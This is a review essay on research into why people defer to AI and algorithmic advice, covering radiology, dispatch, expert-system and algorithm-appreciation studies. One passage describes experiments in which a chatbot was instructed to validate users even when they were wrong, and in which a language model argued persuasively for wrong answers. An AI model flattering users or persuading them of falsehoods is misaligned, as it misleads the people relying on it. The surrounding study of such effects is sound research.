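# How Signs of Authority, Objectivity and Expertise Lead People to Defer to AI Recommendations

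## Deference, authority cues and how researchers measure them

People who receive a recommendation from a computer often already have a view of their own, and they must decide how much of it to give up. Researchers have run experiments on that decision since the 1990s. Much of the work examines how people are influenced by signs that the source is objective, precise or expert, which can sway them whether or not the recommendation is good. The stakes are high in clinical decision support, software that gives clinicians information or recommendations about a particular patient, because a doctor can harm someone by following a wrong recommendation or ignoring a right one.

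In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* (Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues, 2026), ten radiology residents in Craiova, Romania, each read 112 mammography examinations. They graded every breast from 1 to 5 on BI-RADS, the standard scale for reporting breast imaging, where a 4 or a 5 usually raises the question of a biopsy. Four weeks later, they reopened the same cases and saw their earlier grades alongside the output of a commercial program that marks suspicious areas and rates them from "no findings" to "high suspicion". They then decided whether to keep or change each grade, making 2,230 such decisions in total. Sometimes the resident's grade and the program's rating conflicted, and the resident gave way. Where the program's rating was "high suspicion", residents changed 66 of 330 grades, 63 of them upward.

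Anyone who changed a grade had to pick a reason from a short list. Residents attributed 79 of the study's 216 changes to a finding that they had overlooked and the program had marked. In those cases they looked again and saw something that gave them their own grounds for the new grade. For another 70 changes, which are the subject here, they chose "trust in AI over initial judgment".

Doctors will face this situation more often, though so far they use AI more for paperwork and reading than for diagnosis. In the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence*, 72% of physicians reported at least one AI application in their practice, up from 48% in 2024 and 38% in 2023. The survey's headline figure of 81% includes another 9% who were unsure what their practice offers. The most common use was summarising medical research and standards of care, at 39%, three times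 the 2024 share. Only 17% used AI to assist with diagnosis. But a summary of the standard of care is also a recommendation, and doctors can defer to it as readily as to an AI's mark on a mammogram.

### Deference and the beliefs behind it

Deference means giving another source's judgement more weight than one's own, up to replacing one's own with it. The term is neutral here because it is clearer to establish whether someone deferred before judging whether they should have. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "AI deference" for a propensity to follow the AI regardless of its accuracy, which makes deference a fault by definition. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, sets out the standard names for the two kinds of error. Overreliance is accepting an AI recommendation when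 it is wrong, and underreliance is rejecting one when it is right.

Underreliance gets less attention (13 of those 22 experiments measured overreliance and 8 measured underreliance), but it can lead to deaths. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* (Hildt, 2025) describes a randomised trial at Copenhagen's emergency dispatch centre, where a program analysed incoming calls and alerted the dispatcher when it classed one as a cardiac arrest. The program identified more arrests than the dispatchers did, and did so faster. Yet dispatchers who received its alerts did not identify significantly more arrests than dispatchers working alone. They seem to have neglected the alerts, and nobody has studied why. The program gave no reasons for its alerts, and it raised a fair number of false alarms, each of which could tie up an ambulance that someone else needed.

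An authority cue is any sign that suggests a source deserves to be believed, such as a label, a citation, a percentage or a confident tone. Only some cues are related to accuracy. Any effect a cue has presumably comes from what it leads people to believe about the source, and discussions of AI tend to conflate three such beliefs.

A person may see the software as an epistemic authority, meaning a source more likely than they are to reach the truth on a given question. Because the person is comparing the software with themselves, the same program can be an authority for a first-year resident but not for a specialist. Perceived objectivity is the belief that a source is free of bias, emotion and personal interest. Perceived computational expertise is the belief that a machine is especially good at a task because it calculates or has processed a lot of data.

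A person can believe that a program is objective or has great calculating power without accepting its authority. One doctor can think a program is completely objective, since it earns no fee from a biopsy, and still think it reads mammograms badly. Another can believe it has enormous calculating power but suspect that its training data left out patients like this one. A third can accept that it is both objective and powerful but still trust their own judgment, because they examined the patient and the program had only the image. Belief in the program's authority bears directly on whether to defer. Beliefs about its objectivity and calculating power are at most reasons to accept that authority, though people skip this reasoning when they use the mental shortcut that psychologists call the machine heuristic ("a machine produced this, so it is accurate and unbiased").

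Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) observed radiologists at work for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI*. The hospital's paediatric radiologists estimate "bone age", a child's skeletal maturity, by comparing a hand X-ray with standard images. One of them welcomed an AI tool for this because the task was "something a computer is really good at", a remark that shows perceived computational expertise. When the tool's estimates differed from the doctors' own, as they did in most cases, a colleague moved towards treating it as an epistemic authority, saying, "Maybe it's just me and I don't know how to read bone ages."

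Breast radiologists at the same hospital also had an AI tool, and published research had found that it identified cancers about as often as trained radiologists did. They mostly dismissed its marks. "I blow so many things off," one said. After years of unexplained marks on tissue they had already judged normal, they did not consider the tool an authority, whatever they may have thought of computers in general. Kerasidou and Kerasidou, in *Epistemic authority and medical AI*, ask whether medical AI now rivals doctors' own authority, and at this hospital the answer depended on the department.

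Researchers also use the term automation bias loosely. It is the tendency to follow automated advice, or to miss what it did not flag, despite contrary evidence. The clinical review *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that specialists in aviation safety described it first. Missing what the AI did not flag matters a great deal in screening. AuntMinnie's radiology news report *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, from July 2026, says that readers' median sensitivity (the share of cancers they caught) fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly left cancers unflagged. Eye-tracking showed that they also looked at those cases less. Someone who barely looks at a case has hardly formed a judgement to set aside in favour of the AI's, so this kind of automation bias may involve more inattention than deference.

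Anchoring is being pulled toward a value or answer because one saw it first, whatever its source. Even a number with no authority can have this effect. Radiologists often use the word more narrowly, as when *Why we still miss breast cancers* applies it to a reader who keeps an initial diagnosis despite conflicting new evidence. Filippo Pesapane and colleagues in Milan used it for nearly the reverse. In their experiment, described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, they shifted 30% of an AI's mammogram grades by one category and tested how six breast radiologists responded. When the radiologists saw the shifted grade before making their own decision, they followed it in 36.1% of cases, which the team called automation bias. When they saw it afterwards, they revised toward it in 33.9% of cases, which the team called anchoring-related revision. By the definitions used here,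 those revisions are overreliance rather than anchoring, because the radiologists gave up their first answer for the AI's wrong one.

### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

The simplest measure of reliance is agreement, the share of final answers that match the AI's, but it is also the least informative. If a doctor is right on 80% of yes/no questions and an AI is right on 90%, with independent errors, they will agree on 74% of cases without seeing each other's answers, since both are right on 72% and both are wrong on 2%. A 74% agreement rate would therefore not be evidence that the doctor deferred to the AI.

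Most experimenters ask participants for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and ask again, as in 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that without a person's own prior prediction, researchers can't calculate how well that person could have done by combining it with the AI's. The first answer also lets researchers exclude cases where the person already agreed with the advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) counts only answers that initially differed from the advice, and measures how often people switched when the advice was correct and how often they kept their own answer when it was wrong.

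Whether a study finds overreliance can depend on which cases it counts. Suppose a doctor judges a lesion benign, the AI agrees, the doctor keeps the diagnosis, and the lesion turns out to be malignant. About half of the reviewed experiments used an older scoring method that counts this as overreliance, even though the doctor would have made the same mistake without the AI.

Even a measure of switching needs a comparison group, because some people change their minds on any second reading. The Craiova residents changed 9.7% of their grades, but Cîrlig and colleagues had no group that reread the images without AI, so some of those changes might have happened anyway. Some changes also went against the program. Where it found nothing suspicious, residents lowered 67 grades and raised 12. Counting switches also misses deference that doesn't change the answer. In 325 readings, the residents kept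 the grade and changed only their confidence in it, and for 271 of those they gave trust in the AI as the reason.

For numerical answers there is a finer measure, the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A doctor first puts a patient's risk at 40%, sees software that puts it at 60%, and settles on 50%. The weight is (50 − 40) / (60 − 40) = 0.5. In words, the doctor moved half of the distance to the advice. A weight of 0 means that the advice had no effect and a weight of 1 that it replaced the first estimate. Deference in the strict sense begins above 0.5, where the advice counts for more than one's own view. (Anyone who looks the formula up in Raees and Papangelis's appendix will find it upside down, which would make the weight in this example 2.)

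The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first estimate, because the formula divides by zero, and when the two are close, a tiny revision can produce a huge weight. Studies also use different thresholds for reliance. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* counted any weight above zero, so a move from 40 to 41 toward the advice would qualify. Averages can also hide differences in behavior. Five doctors who ignore the advice and five who adopt it fully have the same mean weight, 0.5, as ten who all move halfway toward it. *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?* (2021) therefore reported separately how often people changed their estimates and how far they moved when they did.

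When people have more than one adviser, researchers have to consider the weights together to measure deference. In *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026), participants made forecasts after seeing recommendations from two AI systems, called enterprise AI and personal AI. In their final forecasts, they gave a weight of 0.35 to their own first estimate, 0.37 to the enterprise system's recommendation and 0.28 to the personal system's. Neither recommendation clearly outweighed the participant's own estimate, but together the two made up nearly two-thirds of the total weight.

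### When deference pays

In the earlier example, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the AI is right 90% of the time. Here they make yes/no diagnoses for 1,000 patients. In a second case, a different AI replaces the first. It is right only 70% of the time, but its screen, tone and stated precision make it seem right 90% of the time.

| Per 1,000 patients | AI right 90% of the time | AI right 70% of the time |
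|---|---|---|
| Both right | 720 | 560 |
| AI right, doctor wrong | 180 | 140 |
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 80 | 240 |
| Both wrong | 20 | 60 |
| AI's share of right answers when they disagree | 69% | 37% |
| Accuracy if the doctor always defers | 90% | 70% |
| Accuracy if the doctor never defers | 80% | 80% |

With the better AI, the doctor and the AI disagree about 260 patients, and the AI is right about 180 of them (69%), so a doctor who knows nothing else about the case should defer. With the worse AI, they disagree about 380 patients, and the AI is right about 140 (37%). Always deferring to the worse AI cuts accuracy from 80% to 70%. The two systems look identical on screen, so a doctor who judges them by appearance will treat them the same way.

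If *d* is the doctor's accuracy and *a* is the AI's, the AI's share of right answers in disagreements is *a*(1 − *d*) / [*a*(1 − *d*) + *d*(1 − *a*)]. This share exceeds one half exactly when *a* is greater than *d*. Epistemic authority therefore has to be comparative. A figure like "90% accurate" doesn't show who is more likely to be right in a disagreement unless the doctor's own accuracy on the same kind of case is also known.

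That accuracy varies from case to case. On an easy image that the doctor would get right 95% of the time, the 90% accurate AI is right in only 32% of disagreements. On a hard image that the doctor would get right 60% of the time, it is right in 86%. (This assumes that the AI does equally well on both, which is generous.) It is therefore sensible for doctors to defer when unsure and hold firm when sure, and the Craiova residents did behave that way. They changed 27% of the grades they had first given with a confidence of 2 out of 5, and 3.6% of those given with a confidence of 5.

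The assumption that errors are independent is also unrealistic. Hard cases are often hard for everyone, and in the Copenhagen trial the dispatchers and the program tended to miss the same patients. This overlap makes disagreements rarer and more one-sided. Suppose that, per 1,000 patients, the 80% accurate doctor is right in only 20 of the 100 cases the 90% accurate AI gets wrong, rather than the 80 expected if errors were independent. They then disagree about 140 patients, and the AI is right about 120 of them, or 86%. With or without overlap, the more accurate party is always right in most disagreements on a yes/no question. However, this arithmetic counts all mistakes equally. A missed cancer is usually worse than an unnecessary biopsy, so a doctor may reasonably act on a warning that is probably false.

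The table also shows how much accuracy a doctor loses by always or never deferring. Even with the 70% AI, at least one of the two is right for 940 of 1,000 patients. No doctor could pick the right side every time, but any ability to tell good advice from bad would raise accuracy above 80%, the most that either policy can achieve with this AI, and closer to 94%.

### The source-label experiment

To test whether a cue causes deference, researchers need to vary the cue while keeping the advice the same. In a source-label experiment, they write one set of recommendations and tell a random half of the participants that it came from an AI and the other half that it came from a person. Both groups see the same content at the same moment, so its quality, wording and any anchoring effect are the same for both. Any difference in switching or in weight of advice must therefore come from what people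 believe about the two sources.

The effect of a source label does not by itself show which belief produced it. People might follow advice labeled "AI" because they think it is unbiased, because they think computers are good at such tasks, or because they assume a hospital would not buy a bad system. Distinguishing these explanations requires further measurement, such as mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether an effect operates through a belief that participants report. The result also depends on which human source the AI is compared with. Comparing "AI" with "a student" is a different experiment from comparing it with "a senior specialist", and a difference of zero can mean that people ignored both sources or deferred heavily to both. The effect can also vary by task. In *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, the AI label drew the larger response on three tasks,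 and the human label did so on the fourth, which was spotting sarcasm. This is roughly what one would expect if people think machines are good at calculation and humans are good at recognizing tone, though the label effect alone cannot confirm that explanation.

Any persuasive cue will look helpful in an experiment that uses only right advice and dangerous in one that uses only wrong advice, so researchers need to include both kinds and report them separately. Suppose that when doctors disagree with an AI, they accept 50% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, and that an impressive label raises both figures by 15 points. The doctors now accept more advice but are no better at telling right from wrong, since the gap is still 20 points. With the 90% accurate AI in the table, the label adds 27 correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients and loses 12, for a net gain of 15. With the 70% accurate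 AI, it adds 21 and loses 36, for a net loss of 15.

Xu and colleagues tested a richer cue than a label. They asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole, with help from an AI that was right on 10 of every 12 images. Some participants saw only the AI's answer and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation written by a language model. When the AI was right, its help raised accuracy by 8.6 percentage points without the explanation and 13.4 with it. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 14.6 points without the explanation and 21.1 with it. An explanation carries content as well as authority, so the study does not isolate the effect of the cue, but people did not use the content to catch the AI's errors.

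Averaged over all 12 images, the explanations still did better, with a gain of 7.7 points compared with 4.8. That advantage depends on how often the AI was right. The explanations added 4.8 points on the images where it was right and took away 6.5 where it was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, the explanations would have done net harm with any AI that was right less than about 58% of the time.

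## Expert systems of the 1990s and the belief that computers are objective

Researchers were asking whether people find computers more objective than human advisers long before anyone could consult a chatbot. The computer advisers of that time were expert systems, programs that stored specialists' knowledge as rules and applied them to the facts of a case. Programmers commonly wrote them as IF-THEN statements called production rules. A medical system might contain the rule "IF the patient has a fever AND a stiff neck, THEN suspect meningitis", and it could show a doctor the rules behind its conclusion in the same form.

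It is a little odd to call an expert system objective, because its rules were the opinions of whichever specialists the programmers had consulted, including any bias those specialists had. The computer added consistency by applying the rules the same way every time.

### The same argument from a person and from a program

Dijkstra, Liebrand and Timminga (1998), in *Persuasiveness of expert systems*, effectively ran an early source-label experiment. Their 84 subjects judged advice that the researchers attributed to either an expert system or a human adviser, with the same argumentation in both cases. Subjects thought the expert system was more objective and more rational.

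Subjects could reasonably guess from the label whether the adviser had a personal interest in the outcome, because nobody can tell that from an argument alone. The label's effect on their rating of the adviser's reasoning is more surprising, because they could have checked the reasoning, at least partly, in the argument they were given.

Subjects also thought a problem was easier when the advice supposedly came from an expert system and was written as production rules (IF-THEN statements). Dijkstra and colleagues attribute this result to the combination, so it doesn't show that IF-THEN rules make a problem look easier whoever gives the advice. Perhaps people who see rules presented as a computer's advice assume that the problem has a mechanical solution, which the machine has simply carried out. If so, the format is an authority cue that works by making checking seem unnecessary.

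These are all beliefs about an adviser or a problem, rather than deference. *Algorithm appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) describes the 1998 result more strongly, reporting that participants working on logic problems agreed more with an argument when it came from an "expert system". That would be closer to deference, though agreeing with an argument is still a smaller step than giving up one's own answer because of it.

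### Who agrees with wrong advice

A year later, in *User agreement with incorrect expert system advice*, Dijkstra (1999) gave people incorrect advice from an expert system. Careful and careless readers both accept correct advice, so incorrect advice is more useful for telling them apart because a careful reader has a chance of noticing the error.

Of the 71 subjects, 36 accepted the incorrect advice every time. They reported less mental effort than the 35 who rejected it at least once, scored lower on memory questions, and thought the cases were easier. Dijkstra concluded that the people who agreed had "hardly studied the advice but just trusted the expert system".

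The theory behind this conclusion is the elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo developed in the 1980s to explain persuasion. "Elaboration" means thinking a message through. According to *Elaboration likelihood model*, a page on the theory reference site TheorizeIt, attitude change depends on the quality of the argument, on peripheral cues such as mental shortcuts, and on how likely the person is to elaborate. Someone with the motivation and ability to think a message through takes the central route, where only good arguments persuade. Someone without them takes the peripheral route and goes by surface features, such as who is speaking or how professional the message looks. If the theory is right, a wrong recommendation from an expert system should persuade mainly people on the peripheral route, and they should also work less and remember less,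 which is the pattern Dijkstra found.

But Dijkstra did not assign anyone to read carelessly. The subjects sorted themselves into the two groups by how they answered, and the arrow could point the other way. A person who spots a mistake has a reason to go back over the case, and will then report more effort and remember more of it. Others may have been bored, and would have skimmed advice from anybody. The comparison is between two groups of expert-system users, so it leaves open whether the same people would have waved through a human adviser's mistakes. (It is also a coarse split, since someone who accepted every wrong recommendation except one counts as having disagreed.)

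Logg and colleagues cite the 1999 experiment as evidence that people still prefer algorithmic output after seeing the algorithm err. That is hard to reconcile with Dijkstra's own explanation that people hardly studied the advice, since they would then have had difficulty seeing its errors.

More recent experiments have controlled some of what Dijkstra left to the subjects. In the five experiments of *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants could decline to answer, but access to AI advice nearly stopped them from doing so, even though the advice was usually wrong. They also became far more confident and far less accurate. When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the AI's advice less often, admitted ignorance somewhat more often and got more answers right. The elaboration likelihood model predicts a change in this direction, because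 payment gives people a reason to think about their answers. Even the paid participants, though, said "I don't know" much less often than people who had no AI.

Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, varied the stated source instead. They asked 505 Americans to rate how logical 32 comments on news stories were, from 1 to 5. Half the comments contained a logical fallacy. The comments were the same for everyone, but each person was randomly assigned to see them labeled as written by a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance, or an AI with human assistance, or to see them with no stated author.

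| Stated author | Mean rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| None stated | 2.40 |

This is close to the reverse of the 1998 result. People were more likely to accept bad arguments under a human name, and they rated sound comments about the same under every label. People in the two conditions with a human main author also spent less time on the comments, about 25 minutes compared with 28 for everyone else. Because Nahar and colleagues assigned the labels at random, the difference in time is better evidence for the peripheral route than anything in Dijkstra's comparison.

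People were about as strict with unlabeled comments as with those labeled as AI, so the AI label had little effect and the human label made people more lenient. This fits the theory of persuasion but not the idea that people trust computers without checking, at least for opinions under news stories. The logic problems in the 1998 experiment may have seemed better suited to a computer than these opinions did, and "AI" in 2026 brings to mind chatbots that make things up. Because the two experiments differ in both respects, comparing them can't show which difference matters.

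### The machine heuristic

In *The MAIN Model*, Sundar (2008) named the belief that computers are objective, which Dijkstra and colleagues had measured, the "machine heuristic" and made it part of a wider theory. MAIN stands for modality, agency, interactivity and navigability, features of digital media that can each trigger a mental shortcut about credibility. Agency concerns who or what the source is, and the machine heuristic is the shortcut for a machine source. Waddell (2026), in *The effects of AI attribution, source priming and story topic*, quotes Sundar's original wording, that a machine that chose a news story must be "objective in its selection and free from ideological bias". Waddell also warns that the influence of heuristics varies with the circumstances.

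Sundar's sentence is only about perceived objectivity, but the concept of the machine heuristic has since broadened. Molina and Sundar (2022), in *Does distrust in humans predict greater trust in AI?*, studied online content moderation and distinguished a positive machine heuristic, the belief that machines are more accurate and precise than humans, from a negative one, the belief that machines can't make nuanced subjective judgements. Accuracy and precision belong with perceived computational expertise, so the term now covers beliefs about both objectivity and expertise, and its negative version gives people a reason to distrust machines.

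*Machine heuristic* (Yang and Sundar, 2024) defines the heuristic even more broadly, as the assumption that machines perform better, and develops a scale to measure it. Yang and Sundar wrote candidate items based on this definition and an open-ended survey of 270 people. They gave the items to another 448 people, looked for items whose answers tended to go together, and checked the resulting structure on a further 411 people. The final scale has seven items, and a person's answers to them reflect how strongly that person holds the heuristic overall.

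Yang and Sundar also identified six sets of words that people use to describe machines: expert, efficient, rigid, superfluous, fair and complex. They treat these as "formative" indicators, which together make up the heuristic, whereas answers to the seven items result from it. "Expert" roughly corresponds to perceived computational expertise and "fair" to perceived objectivity. Two people could therefore have the same overall score, one because they see machines as expert and the other because they see them as fair.

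A good score on such a scale should predict how people treat machines in particular. Jung, Piercy and Spence (2026) tested this in *Normalizing AI* with 233 people, who each read a short tweet from the profile of either a human journalist or an AI news bot. Half of the tweets were accurate. People who endorsed the machine heuristic more strongly rated the source as more credible, more objective, more accurate and less biased. But in the full sample, none of these ratings differed significantly between the human and AI sources.

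This result fits poorly with the heuristic. If a machine source triggers this shortcut, people who endorse it more should rate the bot higher, but not the journalist. An association across the whole sample, with no difference between the sources, would also arise if some people simply give generous ratings, both to machines in general and to whatever tweet they have just read. Jung and colleagues did find a difference between the human and the AI among people with high heuristic scores, as the theory requires. But they found it in an analysis they ran after seeing the data, and in a sample this small, such subgroups contain few people. They suggest that the human-or-AI cue is losing its effect as AI becomes normal. That is possible, but one experiment at one date can't show a decline.

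Related survey research on "algorithmic authority" examines whether people treat AI as an epistemic authority, handing it judgements for which they would otherwise turn to a human expert. Milella and Cabitza (2026), in *Perceiving AI as an Epistemic Authority or Algority*, call this inclination "algority". They surveyed 610 people in Italy between November 2022 and January 2024, starting with computer science students and adding people to whom respondents passed the questionnaire. More than 60% were under 26. The questionnaire measured trust in automation, belief that automated systems perform perfectly, and attitudes to authority, then presented situations such as a criminal trial, a loan application and a choice between a navigation app's route and a friend's.

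Trust in automation correlated with willingness to see AI replace experts at 0.26, with preferring an AI's judgement in a criminal case at 0.18, and with taking the app's route at 0.16. Even the largest of these correlations accounts for only about 7% of the variation between people. Belief in perfect performance was no more strongly correlated with these answers. Respect for authority had a slight negative correlation (−0.11) with wanting an AI to judge a criminal case, which suggests that people who defer to traditional authorities do not automatically defer to machines. Milella and Cabitza consider the differences too small to matter much in practice. Every situation was also imaginary, so participants were predicting how they would make choices they may never have faced.

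### Tests that measure behaviour

Beliefs predict behavior somewhat better when researchers record what people do with actual advice. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' stated trust in an AI system correlated at 0.425 with how often they followed its recommendations, and accounted for about 18% of the variation. Participants who reported more trust also tended to use the underlying evidence less (a correlation of −0.29). This looks like Dijkstra's pattern, in which trusting people agree more and read less, and it has the same weakness, because participants were not assigned different levels of trust.

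*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) comes closer to the comparison that epistemic authority involves, because it measures both how accurate people thought the AI was and how confident they were in their own prior view. When the AI contradicted that view, people gave its recommendation more weight if they thought it more accurate, and less if they were more confident in themselves. The effect was modest. Someone who put the AI's accuracy at 90% gave it about 0.07 more weight, on a scale from 0 to 1, than someone who put it at 70%. However, the researchers asked about these beliefs after the experiment, so following the AI may have improved people's opinion of it.

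A more convincing test would change the belief and see whether behaviour follows. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,610 people talked to a chatbot instructed to treat whatever the user had done as justified. One version of the banner above the chat warned that the bot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", which implies that it is not objective. The warnings changed how people perceived the chatbot but did not reduce its influence.

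Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, found a similar gap. Participants answered questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, discussed five of them with a language model that argued for an answer the researchers had chosen, and could then change their answers. In one experiment, participants never learned whether the advice was right. After four conversations in which the model had argued for the wrong answer every time, it still persuaded 89% of the participants who disagreed with it on a fifth question, compared with 90% for a model that had been right every time. These were the questions on which participants felt least sure. Afterwards, participants rated the always-wrong model as incorrect more often than the always-right one, even though they had followed both about equally often.

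Feedback changed that in a further experiment. On the last question, which participants had answered correctly with 95% confidence on average, the model argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had learned the correct answer after each conversation, a model with a perfect record persuaded 67%, and one that had always been wrong persuaded 21%. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors often don't get such quick feedback, because it can take months to find out whether a diagnosis was right.

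The same experiment included something close to a pure authority cue. Some participants had no conversation and saw only a line stating that "The LLM Assistant says" a certain answer is correct. With no argument or feedback, 19% switched from a confident, correct answer to the wrong one if the assistant had been right before, and 16% did if it had been wrong. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 3% would have switched by chance. Conversation led to such switches far more often. The experiment had no matching line from a human adviser, so the result does not show that people switched because the line named a machine.

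A final experiment did include human advisers, and the language model persuaded people in 83% of conversations, compared with 65% for the humans. The researchers called both "an advisor", but 94% of the people who talked to the model guessed that it was an AI, so a belief that machines are superior could have made it more persuasive. But its messages were also about four times as long as the humans' messages, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for the humans.

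Participants with a human adviser could not tell what they were talking to, so their responses help separate the effect of believing that an adviser is an AI from the effect of its messages. About half (53%) thought that the adviser was an AI. If believing that advice comes from a machine makes people defer, they should have been persuaded more often than those who correctly thought that they were talking to a person. The persuasion rate was 51% among those who thought that the adviser was an AI and 47% among those who thought that it was a person, a difference well within chance. The participants formed these beliefs themselves, and a sample of about 120 could easily miss a small effect, but there is no sign of the large advantage that the model had when it wrote its own arguments.

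## The same advice labelled as coming from an algorithm or a person

Jones and colleagues let participants guess whether their adviser was a machine, and the guess made little difference to how often they deferred. But people who guess "AI" may differ in other ways from people who guess "human". In 2019, Logg and colleagues randomly labelled identical advice as coming from an algorithm or a person. They found that people gave the advice more weight when they thought an algorithm had produced it, and called this effect algorithm appreciation. Most researchers at the time expected the reverse, algorithm aversion, in which people give advice less weight because they think an algorithm produced it.

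There is good evidence that people rely more on advice when it is labelled as coming from an algorithm, and also good evidence for the opposite. Much of the apparent conflict arises because studies compare the algorithm with different kinds of people and ask participants to do different things with the advice.

### Six experiments by Logg, Minson and Moore

Logg and colleagues showed everyone the same advice and truthfully described it as coming from either people or an algorithm. They could do this because the advice was an average of many people's guesses, which is both a human opinion and the output of a very simple algorithm. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a man's weight from a photograph, saw advice of 163 pounds, and guessed again. Some read that an algorithm had calculated this figure from past participants' estimates, and the others read that it was those participants'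 average estimate.

In the second experiment, 215 people predicted where ten songs would rank on that week's Billboard Hot 100. In the third, 286 people read a description of a man or a woman and saw a photograph of a possible date. They predicted on a 100-point scale how attractive and funny the man or woman described would find the possible date, and how much he or she would enjoy dinner with them. A fourth experiment repeated the photograph task at a university, with one other participant as the human source.

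| Task | Human source | Weight of advice, human label | Weight of advice, algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A man's weight | Past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song rankings | 275 participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A man's weight, at a university | One participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |

The algorithm label increased the weight of advice by between 0.12 and 0.16. In the first experiment, people's confidence in their final answers also rose from 71 to 80 out of 100 after advice from the "algorithm", but only from 71 to 75 after the same advice from "participants". No average weight in the table exceeds 0.5, so the typical participant did not defer in the strict sense. But individual weights varied so much (the standard deviation was 0.37 under the algorithm label in the first experiment) that some people must have moved more than halfway towards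 the advice.

The human sources were anonymous and had no special knowledge, so an algorithm could easily seem better. In the fourth experiment, the preference may simply have been sensible, since one student's guess at a stranger's weight isn't very reliable. The man in the photograph also weighed 164 pounds, only one more than the advice, so anyone who relied on the advice more became more accurate. An experiment like this can't show whether the label would also lead people to accept bad advice.

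In a follow-up with 671 people, Logg and colleagues told participants exactly where the advice came from. Some got one randomly chosen person's estimate, and others got an algorithm's estimate based on 314 people. Participants gave the person's estimate a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's a weight of 0.34. They would have been most accurate with weights of about 0.5 for the person and close to 1 for the algorithm. They underused both kinds of advice, and they underused the algorithm's by a wider margin even though they gave it more weight.

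Specialists did not predict this result. Logg and colleagues recruited 119 researchers, mostly through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making. They showed the researchers the matchmaking materials, asked them to predict the outcome, and offered better odds of winning a $100 prize for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that people would give the human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's. Graduate students and senior researchers were wrong by similar amounts.

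The old belief that people are averse to algorithms may have arisen because earlier studies often had people choose between an algorithm and themselves. People also discount advice from other people, so someone who rejects an algorithm may just be overconfident. In the university experiment, a third group of 52 people chose which adviser to hear from, and 39 picked the algorithm over another participant. In the fifth experiment, 403 people chose whose estimate would determine their bonus before estimating how US states ranked by departing airline passengers. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88% chose the algorithm, compared with 66% when the alternative was their own.

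So people rated themselves above a stranger, but most still chose the algorithm. The experiment tested more than a label, though, because it described the algorithm as "a sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts" and included no such praise for the other participant. People also chose before making any estimate, so they had no answer of their own to give up.

The last experiment compared 301 members of the public with 70 US national security professionals. Both groups estimated the weight of the man in the photograph and forecast three events: Tesla's electric car deliveries, sanctions over a cyber attack, and Britain's formal notice to leave the EU. The public again gave more weight to advice labelled as an algorithm's. The professionals gave little weight to advice with either label. When the advice was labelled as an algorithm's, their forecasts were less accurate than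 the public's, which Logg and colleagues attribute to their ignoring it.

That conclusion rests on three forecasts, and the advice for one of them was badly wrong, giving a 12% chance of sanctions that did happen. Only 61 professionals completed all four tasks, or roughly 30 per label, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest label effect among them. The professionals' general reluctance to take advice is clearer, and it is relevant to medicine, where the user is usually also an expert.

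### What people do after an algorithm errs

The term "algorithm aversion" comes from a 2015 paper by Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey. In one of their tasks, participants forecast how well MBA applicants would do. Boston University's *Task-Dependent Algorithm Aversion* (2020) summarises their finding that people who had seen an algorithm err preferred to rely on humans, even though this made their forecasts worse. According to Logg and colleagues, participants were more forgiving of their own and other people's mistakes than of the algorithm's.

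Participants in this study who had not seen the algorithm's record either preferred it to the human or had no preference, much as Logg's participants did. The study therefore does not show that people distrust algorithms in general, though later papers often cite it as proof that they do. Both sets of results make sense if people at first give some extra weight to advice labelled as coming from an algorithm, but then discount it more after seeing a mistake than they would discount a person's advice after the same mistake.

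If so, appreciation may not last long in practice. Someone who gets feedback on ten answers from a tool that is right 90% of the time has a 65% chance of seeing at least one mistake. A tool that predicts numbers will be off by some amount nearly every time. Jones and colleagues also found that feedback turned people against an AI, but that AI had been wrong every time, so their reaction was justified. Dietvorst's participants abandoned an algorithm that was still more accurate than the alternative, which is underreliance.

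### Tasks that seem subjective

Aversion can also appear before anyone has seen a mistake. Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019), in *Let the Machine Decide*, summarise their six experiments on whether people trust algorithms less with tasks that seem subjective (open to interpretation and based on opinion or intuition). In one, they ran Facebook advertisements for dating or financial advice from either a human or an algorithm. There was no real difference for financial advice, where 1.8% of people clicked on the human version and 1.6% on the algorithm version. For dating advice, 2.1% clicked on the human version and 0.5% on the algorithm version.

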